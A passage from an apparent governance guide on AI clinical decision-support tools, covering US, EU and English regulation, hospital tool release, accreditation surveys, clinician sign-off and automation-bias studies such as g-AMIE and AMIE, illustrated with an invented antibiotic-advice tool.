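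The 2026 guidance changed the third criterion most. In 2022 FDA treated software that gave one selected answer as a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that the new guidance drops that statement, and that FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. The blog calls the change significant "but also a bit confusing". Such software is still legally a device, and the guidance isn't binding on FDA or anyone else.

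The example tool does not clearly satisfy the condition, because it names one drug when many patients with pneumonia could safely take any of several antibiotics. However, FDA's own examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic. A ranked list of three would clearly meet the third criterion, so the vendor could improve its legal position by changing what the screen shows, without changing the model or its error rate.

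Urgency can make a tool fail the fourth criterion because FDA associates it with automation bias. The agency therefore regards software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device, along with software that uses symptoms and a blood level to recommend the antidote for digoxin, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The example tool might meet the criterion when it advises on a mild skin infection but fail it when it chooses the first dose for suspected sepsis. The committee should ask which of these uses the vendor considered when it concluded that no review was necessary.

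A vendor can also lose the exemption by withholding information from doctors. In one of the agency's examples, software that lists follow-up options after a mammogram is a device, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and doctors have plenty of time to consider the list. Doctors can't see which information from the record it used, how the training cases were spread across sites and patient groups, or which variables drove the result. Software that ranks depression treatments doesn't qualify for the exemption for a similar reason, because it doesn't give doctors the full study reports or identify the studies closest to their patient.

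None of the four criteria sets a maximum error rate. The maker should describe its test results to the doctor, but tools that are unsafe 4% and 0.4% of the time can both qualify. The exemption relies on the doctor's ability to check the recommendation, so it has the same weakness as a risk tier that falls when the sponsor promises human review. However, Congress allows the US health secretary to return a type of software to device regulation after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

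Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 guidance loosens regulation. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without premarket review. Covington says the guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Both descriptions are reasonable, because little has changed for software that reads scans or raises urgent alarms, but a vendor whose tool recommends a single antibiotic in a non-urgent case has a much better argument for skipping premarket review than it had in 2022.

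### What FDA examines in the rest

Software that remains a device and isn't exempt reaches the American market by one of three main routes. Under a 510(k), the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices, requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, normally from clinical studies. In each case, the FDA reviews the intended use, labelling, software documentation and performance data. A 510(k) can rest on tests with stored patient data, so a tool can be cleared without evidence that patients do better when doctors use it.

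The FDA had authorised more than 1,400 AI-enabled devices by March 2026, according to *AI Governance in Health Care*, a guide for hospital lawyers by the law firm Baker Donelson. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices in January. The agency still refers readers to an international document with the same title as the withdrawn guidance.

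Premarket review and tool release are most likely to give different results when a tool is updated. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how it will test them. If FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new submission. But the hospital's committee approved one stated version, so an update can be lawful to sell and still lack tool release. Baker Donelson advises hospitals to secure contract terms that require advance notice of updates and let them pause a tool or return to the previous version. It also says that clearance doesn't replace local validation.

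### England's paired safety standards

In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0129 applies to makers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the health organisations that deploy them. Both cover health software whether or not it counts as a medical device. Software that does must also meet the device regulations.

The two standards have almost the same structure. Each requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training, and a hazard log that lists what could go wrong, how serious it would be and what reduces the risk. Each also requires a safety case, which is a report setting out the evidence and argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The difference is that the vendor and the hospital have different information. For the example tool, the vendor's hazard log might include "allergy field blank", with an on-screen warning as the control.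 The hospital enters that hazard in its own log and adds facts the vendor couldn't know, such as how often its nurses leave the field blank and that no pharmacist works after midnight.

This pairing defines what a certificate leaves to the hospital more clearly than the EU or American rules do, because the hospital has to produce its own safety case and can't simply file the vendor's. Its weakness is that no outside body has to approve either safety case, so a hurried hospital could copy the vendor's hazards under its own name and appear to comply.

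Both standards are mandatory in the NHS. The versions in use date from 2018, before hospitals had language models, and NHS England has been reviewing both. A hospital should check which versions are current before it begins a safety case.

### When a hospital becomes the maker

A hospital that builds a tool, or changes one substantially, can take on duties that normally belong to the vendor. The table gives the probable position in the EU for each of six changes to the example tool, though the details of a case could alter that position.

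| What the hospital does | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Blocks suggestions when the allergy field is blank | The vendor remains the maker, since the hospital has only narrowed the use |
| Adjusts the alert threshold within the range in the instructions | The vendor remains the maker |
| Tunes the model on local records by the vendor's own procedure | The vendor remains the maker if its assessment covered the tuning |
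| Adopts it for children although the vendor specifies adults | The hospital may take on the maker's duties |
| Retrains the model, or adds scanned letters, without the vendor | The hospital probably becomes the maker |
| Builds an antibiotic adviser on a general language model | The hospital is the maker from the start |

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change that the original conformity assessment didn't foresee and that affects either compliance or the intended purpose. Tuning a model may therefore count as one or may not. Epic designed its second sepsis model for hospitals to adjust, but a European hospital that tuned a model its vendor sold as fixed would have a much weaker case that it hadn't made a substantial modification.

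When a hospital becomes the provider, the omnibus requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. These obligations do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that builds a treatment adviser on a chat model whose terms forbid such use could therefore have all of a provider's duties without a right to the documents it needs to meet them.

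The MDR has an exception for devices that a hospital makes for its own patients. The hospital can skip the notified body if it has a suitable quality system, documents the design, publishes a declaration and can justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. It can't make the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity. A large hospital that passes its home-built antibiotic tool to a small neighbouring hospital would lose the exception if the two are separate legal entities. In England, a hospital that builds its own software has to meet both DCB0129 and DCB0160.

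Baker Donelson advises American hospitals to decide early whether software they build is a medical device, and to ask again as its capabilities grow. Using patient records to develop the model may also count as research that an ethics board has to oversee. Liability could become stricter under the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026. It would allow courts to treat an organisation that "substantially modifies" an AI system as its developer, and could make that organisation and the original developer each liable for the full harm. A hospital that fine-tunes models already has good reason to keep the test records a manufacturer would keep.

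### Certifying the hospital instead of the tool

In 2026 the Joint Commission began to offer American hospitals and health systems a voluntary certification called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. Its standards cover five areas, which Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists as governance; data management; risk and bias reduction; monitoring and evaluation; and transparency, education and training. The certification does not cover AI products, so a vendor who advertises that "certified hospitals" use its tool is making a claim about its customers. The certification also does not judge which uses of AI are appropriate, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026).

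Surveyors nevertheless examine individual tools to see how the organisation works. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first to receive the Joint Commission's AI certification, and its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the survey in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The Joint Commission used tracers, a method from its ordinary hospital surveys in which the surveyor follows one case through the organisation. The surveyor picked a tool from the inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor contract, the data behind the hospital's evaluation, the rollout steps and the risk grading. The contract for that tool was long and heavily negotiated, and was with one of the system's biggest partners.

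The surveyor then interviewed people who use the tool, to learn whether they follow it "slavishly", find it helpful or don't know it exists. An emergency nurse answered that staff treat its output as one more data point, like a white blood cell count. That is sensible, but an interview can't establish how often nurses overrule the tool when it is wrong. Klein was also describing a survey his own organisation had passed, and his account includes no error rates.

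A tracer follows a tool from the contract to the ward, connecting documents that are usually kept in different offices. It can reveal, for example, that the contract promises notice of updates but nobody on the ward has ever received any. But a surveyor can trace only a few tools. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's tools have a serious gap in their oversight and the surveyor picks three at random. The chance of picking at least one of them is 27% (1 − 0.9³). Choosing the riskiest tools improves those odds, but the surveyor can't choose a tool that is missing from the inventory.

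Certification may have value in court. Baker Donelson suggests that it would give a hospital externally validated evidence of responsible practice, and that hospitals without comparable arrangements may face closer scrutiny as the standards spread. Certification would be poor evidence about any tool the surveyor did not examine.

### The example tool under all three reviews

Each review is suited to finding different faults. The table shows which of the three reviews are likely to find each of five possible problems with the example tool, assuming the people involved do their jobs reasonably well.

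| Problem | Conformity assessment or premarket review | Tool release | Certification survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses are too high for patients with poor kidney function in every hospital | Should find it | Should find it if experts check enough such patients | Would not test for it |
| Staff here often leave the allergy field blank | Can't find it | Should find it in the silent run | Might, if this tool is traced |
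| Night doctors accept every suggestion | Can't find it | Should find it in a pilot that includes nights | Might learn of it in interviews |
| The vendor changed the model last month | May have reviewed the change, or accepted it in advance | Finds it only if the hospital tracks versions | Should reveal whether anyone tracks them |
| One suggestion in 100,000 causes a rare and fatal interaction | Unlikely before sale; the maker may find it later from many hospitals' reports | Very unlikely | Would not test for it |

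The same product, with the same certificate, can also be acceptable in one hospital and not in another. In the invented sample from the silent run, 12% of suggestions for patients with poor kidney function were unsafe, against about 3.1% for everyone else. If only 2% of the patients in the maker's studies had poor kidney function, the maker would correctly report an overall unsafe rate of about 3.3%. At the example hospital, where 10% of patients have poor kidney function, the rate is 4%. At a hospital with a large kidney unit, where the share might be 30%, the rate would be 5.8%, above the committee's 5% limit.

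Pharmacy staffing also affects how many unsafe suggestions reach patients, but a notified body has no reason to check the rota. In the invented pilot, doctors caught 80% of the unsafe suggestions and a pharmacist stopped the rest. At 8 unsafe suggestions a day, about 1.6 would get past the doctors. If a quarter of those came at night, when no pharmacist was on duty, 0.4 a day would reach a patient, or one every two and a half days.

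An American hospital might have only two of the three reviews, or only its own. If the vendor has correctly concluded that the tool meets all four criteria, the FDA does not review it before sale, and certification is voluntary. The hospital's committee would then also have to ask about the maker's testing and design, which a notified body would have examined in Europe.

### Whether local review duplicates regulation

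The objection that local review repeats regulators' work, but with fewer experts, is partly valid. If 100 hospitals each spend 20 hours reviewing the same vendor's risk analysis, they use 2,000 hours to reach conclusions that a notified body may have already reached. Few hospitals employ anyone who can audit a software company's quality system, and a committee that tries will probably do it badly.

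Makers can also detect rare harms more easily than hospitals can. At 200 suggestions a day, the example hospital would generate 73,000 a year. A fatal interaction that occurs once in 100,000 suggestions would happen there less than once a year on average, and staff might well attribute it to the patient's illness. A maker with 100 such customers would learn of about 73 cases a year if hospitals reported them.

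But the objection does not hold for the parts of local review that depend on the hospital itself. Epic's second sepsis model needed a different threshold in each of the four health systems that tested it, and no reviewer could have worked out those thresholds from the maker's files. A reviewer also can't learn from those files how a hospital keeps its records or how it is staffed.

The committee can save time by relying on the certificate for whatever it covers. It should first check that the version, purpose and patients on the certificate match the application. If they do, it can accept the maker's design process and general testing, read the list of known limits, and focus on local records, the silent run and the pilot. If they don't match, or if no outside body has reviewed the product, the committee has to examine the maker's evidence as well, or share that work with other hospitals.

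Regulators and hospitals could also find out how much local testing is necessary if hospitals that validate the same version of a tool published their error rates next to the maker's figure. If the rates at 30 hospitals were all close to that figure, the next hospital could reasonably run a shorter test. A wide spread, like the one in the sepsis studies, would be a reason to keep the full test even for certified products.

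## Sign-off by one clinician

After tool release, each suggestion still needs output release, usually by one clinician. In an invented case, a 64-year-old man on a general ward develops a fever and a urinary infection one evening. The example tool suggests a full dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. It calculated the dose from a morning blood test, but a newer result, which the laboratory reported at six o'clock, shows that his kidneys are failing.

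The doctor should see the drug, dose, route and duration, the facts they are based on, with dates, and a notice of anything the tool looked for but didn't find. Seeing the date beside the kidney result would prompt this doctor to look for a newer one. The table lists what to check before deciding.

| Check | Where to look | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Need for treatment | The patient, today's notes | The fever has another cause |
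| Allergies | The patient, scanned letters | A reaction nobody entered in the allergy field |
| Kidney function and weight | Latest laboratory result, ward chart | The tool used an old value |
| Other drugs | Drug chart, medicines from home | A second drug that harms the kidneys |
| Earlier infections | Laboratory system | A resistant organism from the last admission |
| Dose and duration | Hospital guideline | A course twice as long as necessary |

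The doctor can then accept, edit, reject or escalate the suggestion. Editing keeps the drug but changes something else, such as the dose. If the doctor rejects the suggestion, they choose another treatment or none. In this case the doctor should reject the gentamicin, because even a smaller dose could harm failing kidneys. A doctor who can't complete a check, perhaps because the patient is confused and has no old letters on file, should escalate. The patient may need a safe first dose of another drug in the meantime. All four choices should take about the same effort, because a screen that needs one click to accept and five to reject steers doctors towards accepting.

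The software should log the tool's version, the inputs and their times, the suggestion as displayed, the reviewer's name and decision, any reason given, and the final order. It should also record when the suggestion appeared and when the doctor acted. An auditor can use these two times to identify a decision made in four seconds, but not to tell what a doctor who took four minutes was reading.

### Committing to a plan first

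Doctors can also write down their own plan before the suggestion appears. Seeing the suggestion first is quicker and may remind a hurried doctor of something they forgot, but it gives the doctor an answer before they have thought about the patient. Writing the plan first might take an extra minute, and it gives the hospital a record of what the doctor would have done alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw the answers from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites its sources, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers but abandoning 23 right ones. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who diagnosed ear images before seeing the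 AI's answer corrected 384 errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses in 1,300 assessments.

Doctors who commit to an answer first can therefore still give up a correct one. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show which order is safer. But without the initial answers, nobody would have known about the 23 and 46 correct answers that doctors gave up. A hospital that can't spare the extra minute for all 200 suggestions could ask for a plan first in a random tenth of them.

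The tool shouldn't see the doctor's plan before it makes its own suggestion, because a suggestion that repeats the plan only looks like a second opinion. In the simulations for *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers gave a language model either an expert clinician's plan or a deliberately poor one and measured how much of it the model repeated.

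### g-AMIE: a doctor must authorise all advice

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google (2025) tested a strict form of sign-off in simulated consultations. They built g-AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that takes a patient's history by text but must not give individual advice. It then drafts a clinical note, with likely diagnoses and a plan, and a message to the patient. An overseeing doctor reads the drafts alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

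In this randomised study, patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care doctors, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, both human groups were barred from giving advice. Twenty more experienced doctors reviewed the drafts without knowing who or what had written them, and independent doctors rated the results.

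| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Warning symptoms covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first, as graded by an AI | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Raters judged overall quality after review favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |
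| Overseer's edits improved the diagnoses | 4 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The AI's cases had the best results, but review did little to improve its diagnoses. The overseers' edits improved them in 4 cases and made them worse in 13. Raters also thought the overseers had edited 26 of the 60 messages inappropriately. However, the overseers consistently corrected invented details and often added advice to seek more urgent care, which the ratings may not capture well.

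Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than doctors in an earlier AMIE study spent on a full text consultation. Reviewing the human-written drafts was slightly quicker, probably because they were shorter.

Vedadi and colleagues caution that they designed the workflow around AI and that the clinicians had no specific training in it, so the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The overseers couldn't question the patient themselves. All the scenarios were constructed, with known answers, and the consultations took place only by text. Google's parent company funded the study.

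### AMIE in a primary care clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. The patients had urgent but not emergency complaints and chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointments. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses. A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it for four reasons, including possible clinical harm.

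The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat, but they added a remark three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. With only 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. This kind of supervision also takes one doctor per chat, so it wouldn't save a hospital much time.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. Doctors who didn't know the source of each treatment plan found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety between AMIE's plans and those of the clinic's staff, but they rated AMIE's as less practical and less cost-effective. The staff had the advantage of examining the patients and receiving AMIE's transcripts. The researchers kept AMIE's treatment plans from both patients and staff, so nobody acted on them. The study had no comparison group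 and excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

In 16 of 60 survey replies, the treating clinician reported having no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. This was partly a technical problem, because research staff sent the documents by email. A hospital that relied on clinicians reading them as a safety check would have gone without that check in about a quarter of those visits.

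Neither study took place on a hospital ward. Ward patients are usually sicker, their treatment can change several times a day, and the doctor reviewing a suggestion has other patients waiting.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

Researchers measure how often doctors follow bad advice by showing them advice the researchers know is wrong. Of these studies, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) most closely resembles treatment on a ward. In it, 259 clinicians, nearly all of whom practised hospital medicine, read written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real ones, and decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. For the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong, they made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time after seeing its predictions.

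Training did not prevent automation bias in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors given error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

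Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. More advanced trainees were also less susceptible in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation of breast imaging decisions.

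Doctors may keep trusting a mistaken AI even when they see how patients respond. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The physicians could have learned from the results that the labels were meaningless, but they struggled to do so.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real care, gave less cause for concern. Researchers could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who hadn't, so the doctors were probably not copying it. But the trial did not test the doctors with deliberate errors, so it provides little evidence of how many errors they would have caught.

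### Fatigue and volume

The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes each, and still followed wrong advice. A ward doctor who gets 20 suggestions a day and spends three minutes on each needs an hour. If the doctor has only 20 minutes free, each suggestion gets one minute, which is barely enough time to open an old letter in the patient's record.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research in aviation, medicine and the military which found that people are more likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to attend to. Fatigue probably has a similar effect, but these trials didn't test doctors at the end of a night shift. For illustration, suppose doctors catch 80% of unsafe suggestions by day and 50% at night, and 2 of the example tool's 8 unsafe suggestions come at night. Doctors would then miss 1.2 of the 6 unsafe suggestions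 made by day and 1 of the 2 made at night, so the night shift would account for 45% of those missed.

Doctors on a ward also see far fewer errors than doctors in these experiments. In the Pakistani trial, half the recommendations in one group were wrong. The example tool makes 24 sound suggestions for every unsafe one. A doctor may therefore accept dozens in a row without finding a fault, and has less and less reason to check the next one closely.

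A hospital could reduce the load by showing a suggestion only when it differs from the order the doctor has begun to write. This would also make doctors choose a treatment before seeing the tool's suggestion. But in the invented silent run, the doctor and the tool both made unsafe choices for 5 of 500 patients, and if they chose the same drug, no warning would appear.

### Whether a human check makes a tool safe

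Review can remove errors and also introduce them. Let e be the share of suggestions that are unsafe, c the share of those that doctors catch and replace with something safe, and h the share of sound suggestions that doctors turn into unsafe orders. The share of final orders that are unsafe is then:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h

For the example tool, e is 4%. If c is 80% and h is 1%, about 1.8% of orders are unsafe, or 3.5 a day. That is less than half the tool's own rate, so review helps. Review would do more harm than good if h exceeded ec/(1 − e), which is 3.3% here. This limit on how often doctors can wrongly override the tool falls as the tool gets safer. If the tool were unsafe only 0.4% of the time, the limit would be 0.3%.

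In some experiments, clinicians often overrode the AI wrongly. In the ear study, clinicians who rejected the AI's answer reached the correct diagnosis only 32% of the time. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even when the AI agreed with it.

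Human review removes many errors from AI-written documents. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. Omissions were harder to find than mistakes in the text. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors deleted the passage, but the least experienced doctor left it in.

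So a human check can make a tool safer, but it doesn't guarantee safety. The benefit depends on whether the doctor has information the tool lacks and time to use it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that overseers must be able to act on what they find, and warn against making people responsible for harm they can't prevent. A night doctor who can reject a drug but can't reach anyone to ask about an alternative is close to that position.

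### Ways to improve the check

Showing doctors the evidence behind a suggestion can make wrong advice more persuasive. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had answered correctly before seeing a wrong answer from CORA kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of CORA's citations supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation did. They also adopted correct advice more often when they thought a citation supported it, in 77% of cases compared with 34% when they didn't. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing.

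Explanations also have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. Putting the latest kidney result beside the dose would therefore probably help more than adding a written justification for the drug.

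Warnings about specific suggestions have better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases, three of which came with wrong chatbot advice. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on benchmarks, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the parts together, so it can't show which helped. A green light on a wrong suggestion could also do harm if all the models made the same mistake.

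A tool can also withhold doubtful suggestions. Jabbour and colleagues hid the wrong predictions from some clinicians and told them that the model was deferring to them. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without any AI. The example tool could cause the same problem because it stays silent when the allergy field is blank. Doctors might take the silence to mean that no antibiotic is necessary, so the screen should show that the tool has not assessed whether the patient needs one.

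Requiring doctors to give a reason for their decisions is a common proposal, but none of these experiments tested it. If doctors have to give a reason only when they reject a suggestion, accepting becomes the easier choice. A hospital could also ask for a short entry when they accept one, such as where they confirmed the patient's allergy status. Doctors may soon type the same words every time, so the hospital should check some entries against the patient's record.

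Hospitals can directly measure how often doctors catch unsafe suggestions by planting some on purpose. Airport security does this with screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A hospital could add unsafe suggestions for fictitious patients to doctors' review lists, with software that blocks any resulting order and tells the doctor at once. Planting them in real patients' records would be too dangerous. If ten doctors each received one a week for four weeks, the 40 cases would give a rough catch rate for the group, but four cases per doctor are too few to judge individuals. The deliberate errors in the trials show that this method can reveal missed mistakes, but they do not show that routine planting makes doctors more careful.

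### Reading an override rate

Hospitals can easily calculate the override rate, the share of suggestions that doctors edit or reject. A low rate can mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking its suggestions. Very different reviewers can also have the same rate, as two invented days with the example tool show.

| | Attentive doctors | Inattentive doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe suggestions overridden | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
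| Sound suggestions overridden | 1 of 192 | 7 of 192 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Unsafe suggestions accepted | 1 | 7 |

In the g-AMIE study, raters judged 68% of the AI's cases favourably and only 43% of those handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, yet overseers accepted 93% of messages from both.

Reviewers also differ widely when they use the same software. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of AI-written words that each doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of this variation reflects specialty and writing style. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% of the 141 who used AI scribes corrected nearly all their notes, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer.

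To interpret its rate, a hospital needs experts to check samples of both accepted and overridden suggestions. Among 100 accepted suggestions, they would expect about 4 unsafe ones with the inattentive doctors and fewer than 1 with the attentive ones. A sudden change in one doctor's rate is also a reason to investigate, though the doctor may have moved to a ward with more complicated patients.

### Laws that require a practitioner's review

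Some American states require clinician review by law. Since September 2025, Texas has let practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record only if they act within their licence and review the records the AI creates to the state medical board's standards. They must also tell patients about the AI. Under a narrower Illinois rule, in force since August 2025, a licensed professional must review and approve any psychotherapy treatment plan that AI generates.

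California requires a notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Another California law allows only licensed clinicians to deny care as medically unnecessary, but it applies to health insurers and so doesn't govern sign-off on a ward.

In the EU, data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The restriction does not apply when a doctor with real authority over the treatment makes the decision, but it may still apply when a doctor approves the AI's suggestion with a token click. The AI Act's separate duty of human oversight will not apply to medical devices until 2028.

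None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. The log can show that a named doctor approved the gentamicin. If the patient's family later asks whether anyone checked his kidneys, the hospital will also need to show that the newer result was on the screen and that the doctor had time to read it.

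## Panel review of individual treatment suggestions

Some suggestions need more than one clinician's sign-off, and hospitals already send many cancer decisions to a panel. A panel is worth its members' time when a wrong choice would do serious or permanent harm, specialists could reasonably disagree about the evidence, and the patient can safely wait a few days. Few of the example tool's 200 daily suggestions meet all three conditions. A six-week course of antibiotics for an infected heart valve might. The first doses have to start at once, but cardiologists, surgeons and infectious-disease doctors can often meet later to decide whether to continue with drugs or operate.

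Panels often change what one doctor proposes. *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons’ Initial Recommendations to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board* compared surgeons' first plans for 216 cancer patients with the decisions of their hospital's tumour board. The board added to the surgeon's plan in 83 cases (38%) and replaced it in 54 (25%), though it switched between curative and palliative treatment for only 5 patients. The study didn't involve AI, and a changed plan isn't necessarily better. Still, if a hospital like the one studied let a surgeon approve AI suggestions alone, it would lose a second opinion that changed more than half of the plans in this study.

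### One case at a tumour board

In a hypothetical case, an AI tool suggests intensive chemotherapy followed by a stem cell transplant for a 71-year-old man whose lymphoma has come back. An earlier cancer drug weakened his heart, but the only record of this is a scan report from another hospital.

Before the meeting, a junior doctor or coordinator gathers the patient's scans, pathology results, past treatments, other illnesses and wishes, and writes down the question for the board. The same person should compare the facts the tool used with the original reports. This check is the best chance to find the heart scan, because the meeting is short. MPost's *Oxford Pilots TrustedMDT* (2026) cites research by Cancer Research UK, which found that British teams often discuss each patient for less than two minutes.

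Someone also has to open any papers the tool cites, and a board with two minutes can't check even one. *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* (Berman, 2025) tested a language model that searched the medical literature and proposed treatments based on the mutations in a patient's tumour. About 17% of its references didn't exist. The model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, was small and is now old, so current tools probably invent fewer.

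At the meeting, the treating doctor presents the case, and the radiologist and pathologist explain their findings. The chair can reduce deference by asking junior members to speak before senior ones, and by asking whoever has met the patient whether the patient could tolerate the proposed treatment. The board then agrees on a plan and should record the reasons, any dissent, the facts that would change the plan, the AI tool's version, and whether members saw the AI's suggestion before deciding. If the board records only that it agreed with the AI, an auditor can't tell whether it reached the plan independently.

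The plan then returns to the treating clinician, who discusses it with the patient and checks that nothing important has changed. In a 2020 survey that Berman cites, analysis and discussion took a median of 38 days at molecular tumour boards, which choose treatments based on genetic findings. A patient's blood counts and wishes can change a lot in that time.

Clinicians don't always carry out the board's plan. In *Breast Cancer Multi‐Disciplinary Team Meetings in a Resource‐Constrained System*, the treatment given matched the recommendation 88% of the time. According to *Translation of oncology multidisciplinary team meeting (MDM) recommendations into clinical practice*, figures from other hospitals are hard to compare because some studies count a single type of treatment and others count every recommendation, including scans and biopsies. For an AI suggestion, the hospital should record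 both the board's decision and the treatment the patient received, because the treatment is what affects the patient.

### When the board should see the suggestion

A hospital can show the AI's suggestion to the board at four points.

| When members see it | Effect on independent judgement | Practical consequence |
|---|---|---|
| In the papers sent out before the meeting | Everyone may start from the same answer | Members have time to check the suggestion and may learn of an option they had forgotten |
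| After members have noted their own plans, before discussion | The hospital has a record of what they thought alone, although discussion may still drift towards the AI | Each case takes slightly longer |
| After discussion, before the board records a decision | The board has a provisional plan, which the suggestion can challenge | A late surprise may get little attention when the meeting is overrunning |
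| After the board has recorded its decision | The suggestion can't influence the decision | The hospital can measure agreement, but the patient benefits only if the board reopens the case |

The experiments on automation bias described earlier tested individuals, and a group could do better or worse. One member may know a fact that shows a suggestion is bad. But if everyone has read the same suggestion and the chair calls it sensible, the other members may each assume that somebody else has checked it. For high-stakes cases, the best compromise is probably to ask the two or three members closest to the question to write down a plan before seeing the suggestion, then show it to the board while there is still time to use it.

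Withholding the AI's suggestion from the board does little good if the board has already read a case summary by the same software. TrustedMDT, which the University of Oxford developed with Microsoft, has separate AI components that summarise the patient's records, work out the cancer's stage and propose treatment. If the summary left out a heart scan, the AI could propose a treatment too strong for the patient, and a board that relied on the summary would see nothing wrong. Somebody who has read the original records should therefore write or check the summary.

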